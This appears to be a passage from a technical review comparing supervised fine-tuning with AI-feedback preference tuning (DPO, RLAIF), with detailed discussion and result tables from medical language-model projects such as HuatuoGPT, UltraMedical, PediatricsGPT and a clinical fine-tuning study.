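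The amount of information in each kind of data may explain some of this. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 wrote none of the training answers. It made about 41,000 choices between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from a smaller model, and each choice carries at most one bit of information. When GPT-4 was the teacher, it wrote 46,000 complete answers.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only if the base model is strong and the judge is more capable than the teacher. They based the first condition on Llama 7B, which gained little from AI feedback. Its own answers could have made uninformative pairs, so the researchers also trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs built from each other's answers. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. For each model,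 the difference between the two sets of pairs is not much larger than the sampling error, so the weakness seems to lie in the base model rather than the data.

### Why copying a good teacher can win

To explain the second condition, Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, which reduces the task to choosing one of 100 actions with different rewards. Each action stands for a complete answer.

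1. The teacher's actions cluster around the 80th percentile of reward, and the student's around the 40th.
2. SFT fits a policy to 500,000 of the teacher's actions, so the student ends up behaving much like the teacher.
3. For AI feedback, the student supplies 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the true reward determines the labels.
4. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the labels. The researchers then compute the best policy exactly, using the formula behind DPO with the student's starting policy as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$.
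5. The resulting policy is better than the original student, but earns less on average than the one that copied the teacher.

The formula can only multiply probabilities that the student already has. Suppose the student takes an excellent action once in a billion tries, and that action's reward is 1 point higher than that of the student's usual actions. The formula multiplies its probability relative to those actions by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which still leaves it at roughly 1 in 45,000. Such a rare action will also be missing from almost any set of 500,000 pairs, so its learned reward is a guess. A lower $\beta$ would amplify good actions more, but it would also amplify errors in the reward model.

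The simulation also suggests that feedback should outperform SFT when the student sometimes gives better answers than the teacher typically does. Feedback can concentrate probability on those answers, whereas SFT copies the teacher's full range of answers, including the weak ones.

But the bandit simulation doesn't match all the experiments. Both actions in a simulated pair come from the student, whereas in the real runs one answer came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained an answer of GPT-4's quality, and feedback still added almost nothing. Perhaps training the student to prefer GPT-4's answer to its own teaches it little more than SFT on the same answer would.

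### Weaknesses in the test

Sharma and colleagues expected their choice of evaluator to favour AI feedback, but later experiments on preference leakage suggest that it favoured SFT on GPT-4's answers more. Some of that baseline's success may therefore come from GPT-4 giving higher scores to answers in its own style. This bias explains less of the result in the runs where GPT-4 was the teacher for both methods.

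Some developers now use a separate evaluator. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes a system that uses one large model as both teacher and training judge, and a model of a different generation from the same provider as the final evaluator. This probably reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because some bias still appeared between models of the same series in the leakage experiments.

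The researchers also tuned SFT more than DPO. They tried three learning rates for SFT, but ran DPO with one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for every model. Other comparisons have undertuned SFT. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) re-examined four published comparisons between SFT and on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of it. Tuning alone raised the SFT baselines by 1.3 to 6.9 points. A lead of a few points for either method therefore means little unless the researchers have tuned both.

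The conclusion about AI feedback is also based only on offline DPO, which did much worse on chat than semi-online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that carefully tuned online methods can beat DPO on harder preference data, especially when exploration matters. In the bandit, too little exploration limited the effectiveness of feedback.

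Sharma and colleagues did not extend their argument to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and contractors who write answers in bulk may not do their best work, so human-written SFT targets are often worse than the answers the same people would prefer to read. This difference in difficulty could be greater in a specialist field, where a consultant might spot a wrong dose in seconds but need half an hour to write a full answer.

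### Newer comparisons

The closest repeat with newer models is *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 on answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained. DPO on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with worse answers from a smaller one, improved the model more than SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. The measure was an average over 11 benchmarks, only one of which was a chat win rate, so an evaluator's stylistic preferences affected the result much less than in the 2024 study.

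| Preference pairs used for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, with labels from GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, mostly from much larger models, with labels from GPT-4o | 63.0 |

This result counts against the earlier finding that preference tuning adds almost nothing after SFT on a strong model's answers, but it doesn't quite refute Sharma and colleagues. Geng and colleagues note that their starting model had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so it may have had less to learn from imitating Qwen. They also reported the best of the available pairings for each model that wrote the preferred answers, whereas SFT involved no pairings to choose from.

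This result also gives little support for using AI judges. Geng and colleagues used a simple rule to label the pairs, always preferring the larger model's answer. The rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave no higher average score. The gain came from the contrast between the answers, which the rule could identify without an AI judge.

Training on contrasting pairs of answers can push a model beyond the answers it was trained on, as a small experiment showed. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in an answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far past the preferred three headings. This effect is useful if the preferred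 answers are more accurate. But if a doctor's preferred answers are only a little more cautious than the rejected ones, it could produce a model that hedges everything.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match. The useful part of the training signal is

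$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

A student at 0.8 gets a signal of 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 from teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, and the same signal from teachers at 0.9 and 0.7. The student improves if this signal exceeds a noise term, which is large when the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. Unrelated errors rarely align when the model has many parameters. But language models trained on the same web text may well share misconceptions about a specialist subject, in which case the theorem gives less reason to expect improvement.

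DPO made the student worse when the researchers paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, which looks like the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It pairs reasoning and answers from Qwen3 32B with those from Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on the larger model's outputs hurt performance, while DPO on the pairs improved it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7 and the score on a coding benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, stayed at about 85. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions,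 fell from 83.9 to 80.6, though reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards later raised it to 89.0. Developers of a specialist model that must follow strict report formats would want to check for a similar loss after DPO.

The same pairs don't automatically work in another model. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first attempt at DPO on the 7-billion-parameter version of the Olmo data left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A mechanism for balancing the load across these subnetworks was changing which ones handled which tokens. After the developers switched it off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. A poor DPO result can therefore come from an engineering fault rather than from the preferences.

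Evidence on how to build preference pairs is mixed. *AIR* (2025) supports Sharma and colleagues' choice to pair one answer from the policy with answers from other models. This beat pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the policy alone by 2.56. On mathematics, however, *3D-Properties* (2024) reports the best results when both answers came from the policy. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) could reconcile these findings, with evidence that the policy's own answers help mainly where an answer is objectively right or wrong and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. If so, Sharma and colleagues' pairing was reasonable for chat but might understate the benefit of AI feedback on, say, medical exam questions.

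Imitation methods have also changed since 2024. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), SFT on the answers of three larger teachers did no better on competition mathematics than on-policy distillation from the same teachers, though with only one run for each. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO beat on-policy distillation from a 27-billion-parameter teacher on text, image and video tasks. The ranking was the same under each of the eight judges that graded the free-form answers. This is only indirect evidence for AI feedback, because GRPO can also learn from answer keys, but it shows that copying a stronger model isn't always better.

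### When judging is easier than writing

One result from Lee and colleagues doesn't fit the stronger-teacher objection, because the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The task was to write helpful replies. The judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Human raters preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time.

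The likely explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning a model can recognise a better answer than it usually writes. Swamy and colleagues favoured the same explanation for the advantage of online DPO. Sharma and colleagues were sceptical, and cited earlier evidence that language models are often better at answering than at judging.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap depends on the task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a gap in creative writing when a model picks the best of several of its own drafts. The gap was larger for Qwen3 8B than for Qwen3 4B, and grew with the number of drafts. For facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the gap is robust only within a certain range of exposure to a fact in training. An earlier study found no gap on a set of trivia questions, perhaps because the model had seen those facts so often that it could already state them.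 Specialist facts that appear only occasionally in the training data might fall within the useful range, but a judge that has never seen a drug interaction in training can neither state nor recognise it.

A model can also be much smaller than the one whose answers it judges. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo label pairs of answers separately for about a dozen qualities, such as factuality and conciseness, and trained a small reward model for each. Human raters found that reward models built on GPT-2 Medium, which is about a twentieth of the size of Llama 2 7B, guided Llama about as well as a single reward model built on Llama itself. The paper compared this method only with other forms of AI feedback, so SFT on GPT-3.5's own answers might have done better than either.

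A specialist model that ranks held-out pairs correctly after DPO may still give poor answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models were trained, using the implicit reward on which DPO relies, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models learned to recognise correct routes accurately but couldn't produce them.

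A developer can widen the gap between judge and writer by giving the judge something the writer doesn't have. *RLSR* (2025) suggests letting the judge run code, consult reference data or use a physics simulator. The developer can also give the judge a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites evidence that direct scoring without one gives a poor reward signal, which suggests that the success of direct scoring on helpful chat may not carry over to harder material. But a developer who has a reference answer can also use it as an SFT target, so the stronger-teacher objection applies here too.

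The case for a judge is therefore strongest when the extra resource can check an answer but can't supply one. For the patient on warfarin, a judge with an up-to-date table of drug interactions could reject the ibuprofen answer even if it couldn't write good advice itself. The model in training would still have to suggest paracetamol occasionally on its own, or the judge would have no better answer to reward.

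## Medical assistants: HuatuoGPT and UltraMedical

In May 2023, HuatuoGPT, a Chinese model for online medical consultations, supplemented its judge's input with a real doctor's reply to the same patient. A year later, UltraMedical used GPT-4 to rank eight answers to each of about 100,000 medical questions. Newer models have overtaken both, but the two projects are still useful to compare. HuatuoGPT's developers asked doctors to grade the finished model but did not measure what reinforcement learning had added to it. UltraMedical's developers measured the effect of their preference stage, though mostly on multiple-choice exams.

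### Why HuatuoGPT's judge saw the doctor's reply

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, saw problems with both obvious sources of training answers, ChatGPT and doctors on consultation websites. ChatGPT wrote long, clear and patient replies, but it refused to diagnose or prescribe and rarely asked questions. The doctors asked questions and made diagnoses, but they were short of time, and their replies were terse and sometimes incoherent.

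The SFT data therefore combined text from ChatGPT and real doctors. ChatGPT supplied 61,400 single answers and 68,888 conversations, in which one copy played the patient and another the doctor. Real doctors supplied 69,768 single answers and 25,986 conversations, which a language model rewrote in a fuller and kinder style. The researchers trained Bloomz, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, on this mixture and some general chat data before the feedback stage.

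1. The tuned model wrote several answers to questions that a doctor had already answered.
2. A judge such as ChatGPT received the conversation so far, the patient's question, the doctor's reply under the heading "Standard answer", and two of the model's answers. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, conciseness and similarity to the standard answer.
3. The researchers used the rated answers to train a reward model, which began as a copy of the SFT model.
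4. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward, minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. It updated only the last two layers of the network.

ChatGPT was weak at medicine, especially in Chinese, so it could not reliably judge a diagnosis on its own. The doctor's reply makes the task easier, because ChatGPT only has to check whether an answer agrees with the doctor's diagnosis. If the doctor told a patient on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, ChatGPT can mark down an answer that recommends ibuprofen, even if it doesn't know that the two drugs interact.

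The doctor's mistakes also affect the judge's scores. If the doctor overlooked the warfarin and recommended ibuprofen, the wrong answer would score higher. A sound answer may also lose points for differing from the doctor's, since similarity is one of the criteria. The criteria are also slightly inconsistent, because the prompt lists conciseness whereas the researchers' account of the method lists informativeness.

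The stronger-teacher objection has a reasonable answer here, because a doctor's terse reply can be a poor SFT target and still contain the right diagnosis. But the researchers had already dealt with the terseness by having a language model rewrite the replies for SFT. The most important baseline is therefore SFT on more of these rewritten replies, which they did not report.

### How HuatuoGPT performed

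GPT-4 and doctors compared HuatuoGPT with four other models, including BenTsao and DoctorGLM, two earlier Chinese medical models trained with SFT alone. The comparison covered answers to 100 single questions, taken from search queries, and conversations in which ChatGPT simulated patients from 100 real cases. The doctors reviewed the conversations for 50 of those cases.

| Opponent | GPT-4's average scores, single questions | GPT-4's average scores, conversations | Doctors preferring HuatuoGPT, single questions | Doctors preferring HuatuoGPT, conversations |
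|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenTsao | 8.68 to 3.47 | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| DoctorGLM | 8.56 to 4.09 | 8.72 to 5.63 | 98% | 86% |
| ChatGPT | 7.73 to 7.64 | 8.42 to 7.85 | 52% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 7.06 to 8.26 | not tested | 10.5% | not tested |

HuatuoGPT clearly beats the older medical models. The researchers also claim that it outperforms ChatGPT, its teacher, in most cases, but the evidence for this is much weaker. A 58% win rate over 50 conversations means 29 wins, and a model only as good as ChatGPT would do at least that well about one time in six. Each doctor graded only one pair of models, so the level of agreement between doctors is unknown. GPT-4's evaluation showed a clearer lead in conversations, but its instructions told it to consider doctor-like language and the ability to ask about symptoms, both of which the training had targeted. On single questions, GPT-4 scored HuatuoGPT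 higher for diagnosis and for interpreting test results, and ChatGPT higher for treatment plans and medical advice.

The third kind of evaluation measured word overlap with reference answers on three Chinese question sets. HuatuoGPT beat ChatGPT on all three, but a small T5 model fine-tuned on the same sets beat HuatuoGPT on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest matching sequence of words. The researchers doubt that such metrics suit medicine, where many answers can be right.

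None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The preprint's only evidence on that stage is the models' answers to one question, from a patient with small blisters on the hands and peeling fingers. The model without reinforcement learning suggested eczema or contact dermatitis and recommended avoiding irritants. The full model asked how long the symptoms had lasted and whether the patient had any allergies, as a doctor might. But a version trained by SFT on doctors' data alone also asked follow-up questions, so a different data mixture might have been enough to produce this behaviour. The full model also wrongly told the patient that this kind of blistering eczema comes from a viral infection. One example is too little evidence to attribute that error to the reward, but it shows that an answer can become more doctor-like in manner and less accurate at the same time.

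### How UltraMedical collected its preferences

In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 410,000 medical instructions from ten datasets. Roughly half are multiple-choice questions, a fifth concern research abstracts, and the rest are open-ended questions and dialogues. Some come from existing collections, such as the US licensing-exam questions in MedQA. The researchers generated others from textbooks and Wikipedia articles, and by making MedQA questions more complicated. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the instructions for difficulty and dropped many of the easier ones.

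GPT-4 Turbo, a strong teacher model, wrote the answers for SFT. When a question had an answer key, the researchers checked the answer against it and, if it was wrong, had GPT-4 Turbo try again with worked examples, which removed many of the errors.

For the preference data, the researchers chose about 100,000 of the highest-rated instructions and collected eight answers to each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, five open models and UltraMedical's own 8-billion-parameter SFT model each wrote one. A newer version of GPT-4 then scored and ranked all eight. The researchers chose the newer version because they worried that GPT-4 would favour its own answers, but the later leakage experiments suggest that this only partly helps. GPT-4's answer also won any tie for first place, which gave it a small advantage. For DPO, the top answer became the preferred one and a random answer from the rest became the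 rejected one.

The whole dataset cost about $20,000, mostly in GPT-4 fees. That is well below the range Lambert gives for human preference data, even before counting the cost of doctors' time.

### A reward model for medicine

Eight ranked answers give up to 28 pairs per question. After dropping ties, the researchers had about 1.8 million medical pairs, which they combined with general-domain pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

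To test GPT-4's preferences, the researchers set aside 1,000 pairs and gave them to three people with at least three years of biomedical research experience. They kept the 777 pairs on which at least two of the three agreed. In 163 of these, about 21%, the humans disagreed with GPT-4's preference. The researchers had deliberately included pairs with close scores, so this figure doesn't estimate GPT-4's error rate on the full dataset. The annotators could also see GPT-4's scores and explanations while they voted, so the figure may understate the disagreement.

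| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Pairs of equal length | Pairs where humans overruled GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | 94.1% | 73.5% | 77.2% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Best general model that compares two answers | 95.8% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Best general model that scores one answer | 92.9% | 70.4% | 67.2% | 73.6% | 76.0% |

Medical training brought a modest gain, mostly on pairs of equal length, where a model can't simply pick the longer answer. The second-last column contains only pairs that GPT-4 labelled wrongly. Surprisingly, a reward model trained largely on GPT-4's labels still agreed with the human annotators on 77% of them, and general reward models did nearly as well. One explanation is that many of GPT-4's errors were one-off slips, which average out over 1.8 million pairs. That would be encouraging for AI feedback, but this comparison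 can't detect mistakes that the annotators and GPT-4 share.

A second test had reward models choose the best of several answers to exam questions. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, average accuracy was 68.6% for a single answer and fell to 62.9% when a general reward model chose among several. The medical reward model, which is the same size as Llama 3 8B, raised accuracy to 71.4%, but a majority vote did equally well. The medical reward model was less useful with the larger 70-billion-parameter UltraMedical models, where the vote was consistently better.

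### What preference tuning added

The researchers tried four versions of the preference stage. Offline DPO and KTO used the pairs GPT-4 had ranked. The iterative versions sampled five new answers to each question from the SFT model and used the medical reward model to form the pairs. This table gives average accuracy over nine medical tests for models trained on the mixture of medical and general data. The voting columns show the accuracy of the most common answer among several samples.

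| Training | 8B, single answer | 8B, majority vote | 70B, single answer | 70B, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.6% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 78.4% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 77.3% | 78.3% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 76.7% | 78.0% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 77.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| SFT, then iterative KTO | 77.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

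SFT accounts for about 7.3 points of the smaller model's improvement over Llama 3 Instruct, and the best preference method accounts for another 1.6. The two stages contributed about equally to the larger model's improvement, but only because SFT had so little room to improve it.

Even these gains are less reliable than the average suggests, because it gives nine tests equal weight, though one has 4,183 questions and another has 100. On the three largest tests, iterative DPO changed the smaller model's accuracy by −0.3, +0.7 and 0 points, so almost all of its average gain came from the six smaller tests. Offline DPO did slightly better on the three largest, gaining 0.4, 1.6 and 0.2 points. The researchers also tried three learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for the preference methods, but reported only one learning rate for SFT. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, tuned SFT more than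 DPO.

In the majority-vote columns, the SFT model did as well as the DPO model or slightly better at both sizes, and the same was true of the versions trained on medical data alone. DPO seems to have made the models more likely to give, at the first attempt, an answer they already tended towards. If it had taught them new medicine, its advantage should have remained after the vote. The improvement at the first attempt is still useful, because a vote requires the model to answer every question many times.

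Zhang and colleagues concede that the improvements are "not particularly significant" and blame the off-policy pairs. Their iterative runs only weakly support this explanation, since fresh answers improved on offline DPO by just 0.2 points and on offline KTO by 0.7. They had enough compute for only one round, so more rounds might have helped. Another possible explanation, in line with the stronger-teacher objection, is that GPT-4 had already written the SFT answers, so its rankings had little to add. The iterative runs also don't test AI feedback alone, because for questions with an answer key, the preferred answer had to be correct and the rejected one incorrect. The reward model only chose among the remaining answers.

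On general benchmarks, the researchers compared the finished models with Llama 3 Instruct but not with the SFT versions, so the effect of preference tuning is unknown. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than its Instruct counterpart on school maths problems (75.9% against 79.6%) and the chat benchmark MT-Bench (7.64 against 8.10), but had a higher length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate (30.7% against 22.9%). The larger model scored nearly 5 points lower than its counterpart on MMLU. The comparison also included K-QA, a set of free-form clinical questions, on which both models had lower hallucination scores than their counterparts (0.095 against 0.194 for the smaller model and 0.090 against 0.136 for the larger). K-QA is the closest test in the study to a consultation, but GPT-4, which had also served as teacher and judge, graded the answers.

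### PediatricsGPT: pairs without a judge

*PediatricsGPT* (2024) describes a Chinese model for children's medicine whose developers built preference pairs without a judge. They took 15,556 questions and rephrased the existing answers in a more humane style to make the preferred ones. The rejected answers came from a weaker medical model given the same questions. The developers assumed that the rephrased answer in each pair was better. Geng and colleagues showed that a rule of this kind can work, but here it also rewards the style the developers chose.

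The developers ran the ablation that HuatuoGPT's preprint lacks. Their loss was DPO with an added SFT term on the preferred answers. They also retrained the model without the preference stage, with plain DPO, and with RLHF. GPT-4 and a panel of three doctors compared each version with ChatGPT on five benchmarks of 300 prompts. The averages over the five benchmarks are below.

| Preference stage | Win rate against ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Win rate against ChatGPT, doctors |
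|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 41.8% |
| Plain DPO | 54.4% | 42.6% |
| RLHF | 55.0% | 43.6% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 55.8% | 44.6% |

In the doctors' evaluation, the full preference stage added 2.8 points. The gain is small but appeared on all five benchmarks. Plain DPO added less than a point, so much of the benefit may come from the SFT term, which is more training on the preferred answers. A baseline trained with SFT on only those answers would have settled this. The developers also ran another round of SFT after the preference stage, which could have overwritten part of its effect. By comparison, leaving out the continued pretraining on medical text lowered the score in the doctors' evaluation by 6.4 points.

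GPT-4's ratings and the doctors' ratings differ far more on how good the full model is than on how much it improved. GPT-4 rated the full model above ChatGPT on four of the five benchmarks, whereas the doctors did so on only one. GPT-4 had helped to write the training data, so its higher ratings aren't surprising.

### Medical models since 2025

Many specialist projects never took up preference tuning. *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the training stages of 24 models, 20 of which stop at SFT. Of the other four, HuatuoGPT uses RLAIF, and the remaining three use RLHF, DPO and KTO, one method each.

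Elsewhere, reinforcement learning for reasoning has largely replaced the preference stage. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent pattern of using SFT as a "cold start" and then refining the model with reinforcement learning. *InfiMed2* (2026), a model for medical images and text, is a typical case. After SFT, its developers applied reinforcement learning using 19,529 questions about medical images and 2,000 written US licensing-exam questions. The model answered each question eight times, with 90% of the reward based on correctness and 10% on format. The developers favoured questions that the model got right three to five times out of eight, so that scores varied among the eight answers. *MedGuideX* (2026) similarly follows SFT with GRPO, using 4,963 questions derived from clinical guidelines.

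Some of the newer projects report the ablations that were missing in 2023. In *MedPsy* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.9% on a quick set of medical tests after reinforcement learning alone, and 62.3% when two SFT stages came first. Reinforcement learning added about as much in both cases, so neither it nor SFT could replace the other. Replacing a four-level reward that took the reasoning into account with a simple 1 for right and 0 for wrong changed the average by no more than a point. The choice of questions mattered more. In the second round of reinforcement learning, selected questions raised the score on MedXpertQA, a difficult reasoning exam, by 6.1 points, while random ones raised it by only 1.1.

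*FaithMed* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a detailed reward that scores individual reasoning steps on whether they follow evidence-based practice. This reward added 6.1 points to a 1.7-billion-parameter SFT model and 5.3 to a 4-billion-parameter one. Combining a reward for the final answer with a single score for the whole chain of reasoning improved results little or not at all after SFT, and sometimes made them worse. All these gains over SFT are larger than those UltraMedical's developers got from preference pairs, but the base models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Gains from rewards based on an answer key also don't show that feedback from an AI judge works.

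Judges are still necessary where no answer key exists, and developers now check them more carefully. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses AI-graded checklists to train a model for hospital decisions. It tests five preference models as judges, using only pairs of answers on which two clinicians independently agreed, and randomises the order of the answers. Showing two of the judges five examples of clinicians' verdicts did not help. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) tests how well judges assess answers about medical images on six qualities, including accuracy and comprehensiveness, using labels from physicians who followed written guidelines.

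Tuning a model on medical answers doesn't automatically make it a good judge of them. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot faulty steps in medical reasoning. In one category, a later UltraMedical model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, was only 57.6% accurate. Even accurately predicting which answer people prefer may not be enough. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. A patient may, for example, prefer a kind, detailed reply that recommends the wrong drug. The paper also warns that models with strong benchmark scores can be brittle in open-ended clinical situations.

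## Clinical text tasks: supervised fine-tuning against direct preference optimisation

A hospital department that wants to sort its own patient messages faces a simpler decision than UltraMedical's developers did. It may have a few thousand labelled examples, and after SFT on them it must decide whether DPO is worth adding. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on four common clinical tasks. No AI judge chose between answers for the training data, so the results are evidence about DPO but not about AI feedback.

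### Four tasks and their preference pairs

The researchers tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v2, separately for each task. They began with SFT and kept the version that did best on a small development set. DPO started from that version and used the same prompts and preferred answers, plus a rejected answer for each prompt. The final comparison used separate test cases.

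| Task | Training examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection | 300 | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | Physician's label |
| Triage patient messages | 1,300 | Physician's decision | The other decision | Physician's label |
| Answer licensing-exam questions | 4,095 | Answer key | A random wrong option | Two physicians, with a third for disagreements |
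| Summarise discharge notes | 4,500 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2 7B's summary | GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

For the infection task, the model had to distinguish an infection from white blood cells in the urine without symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the passages, and three physicians corrected and varied them. The article gives the dataset's size as 700 in one place, but the dataset's parts add up to 800, the number of passages the researchers requested.

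The triage messages came from real patients at Stanford's outpatient clinics. Savage alone decided whether each message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it. The researchers left out ambiguous messages, which makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The exam questions came from MedQA with the answer options removed, so the model had to write its own answer.

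### How much DPO added

The table reports accuracy for the exam questions, GPT-4's average rating for the summaries, and F1 scores for the other tasks. An F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, SFT | Llama 3, SFT then DPO | Mistral, untuned | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, SFT then DPO |
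|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage, who should answer | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Triage, urgency | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The results section gives Mistral a score of 0.58 after SFT for choosing who should answer, but the abstract gives 0.52. DPO's gain on this task was therefore either 0.08 or 0.14.

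The researchers compared the models' summaries with a paired t test. For the other tasks they used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. They set the significance threshold at .01 to allow for five tasks. DPO significantly improved on SFT in seven of the ten comparisons, all with P values of .004 or less, so these gains would remain significant after a correction for ten tests. The tests don't account for chance differences between training runs, though, because each figure comes from a single tuned model. The researchers also tried four learning rates with both methods but three values of $\beta$ with DPO as well, so they had more chances to find a good setting for DPO.

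The exam results are the most convincing, because physicians graded them and agreed on 97.2% of the answers. Llama 3's gain of 8 points equals about 33 of the 410 test questions, but the best model still got 60% of the questions wrong. The untuned Llama 3 scored 7%, although the same model averaged 68.6% on UltraMedical's mostly multiple-choice tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of answer the graders wanted.

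Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for simple tasks with clear rules, while DPO helps with more complex ones. But SFT had already brought both models to 0.97 or above on the infection task, so DPO had almost no room to improve them. A harder task with equally clear rules would be a better test. An earlier preprint of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), included one that the journal article leaves out, in which the models had to name the cause of a low blood sodium level from three laboratory values. Llama 3 scored 0.18 before and after SFT, and its rise to 0.27 with DPO was not significant. Mistral did not improve with either method. Clear rules are therefore not enough for SFT to succeed.

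### What the rejected answers add

To explain their results, Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while the negative examples in DPO lead to deeper comprehension. They did not test this idea, and it fits the triage results poorly. Triage has only two possible labels, so the rejected answer adds no information. If the correct label is "urgent", the wrong one must be "non-urgent", and SFT already lowers the probability of the wrong label as it raises that of the correct one.

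The two losses are in fact very similar in this case. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$ and the other label $1-p$. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and let $z_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Both losses fall as $z$ rises, but they weight the examples differently. SFT pushes $z$ up with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.9 if the correct label has a probability of 10% and 0.05 if it has a probability of 95%. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO starts with a strength of 0.05 on every example, which falls only to 0.043 once $z$ has risen by 3. SFT therefore concentrates on the messages the model gets most wrong, some of which may have inconsistent labels, while DPO pushes almost evenly on all messages. This more even weighting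 could help a model learn one doctor's triage habits, which wouldn't require deeper comprehension. Another possible explanation is that SFT was poorly tuned, since it made no significant difference to either triage decision in either model.

In the exam task, the rejected answer adds information because it is a plausible mistake. The researchers could have tested how much this matters by using rejected answers from unrelated questions. If DPO had still helped, the contrast between similar answers could not have been the reason.

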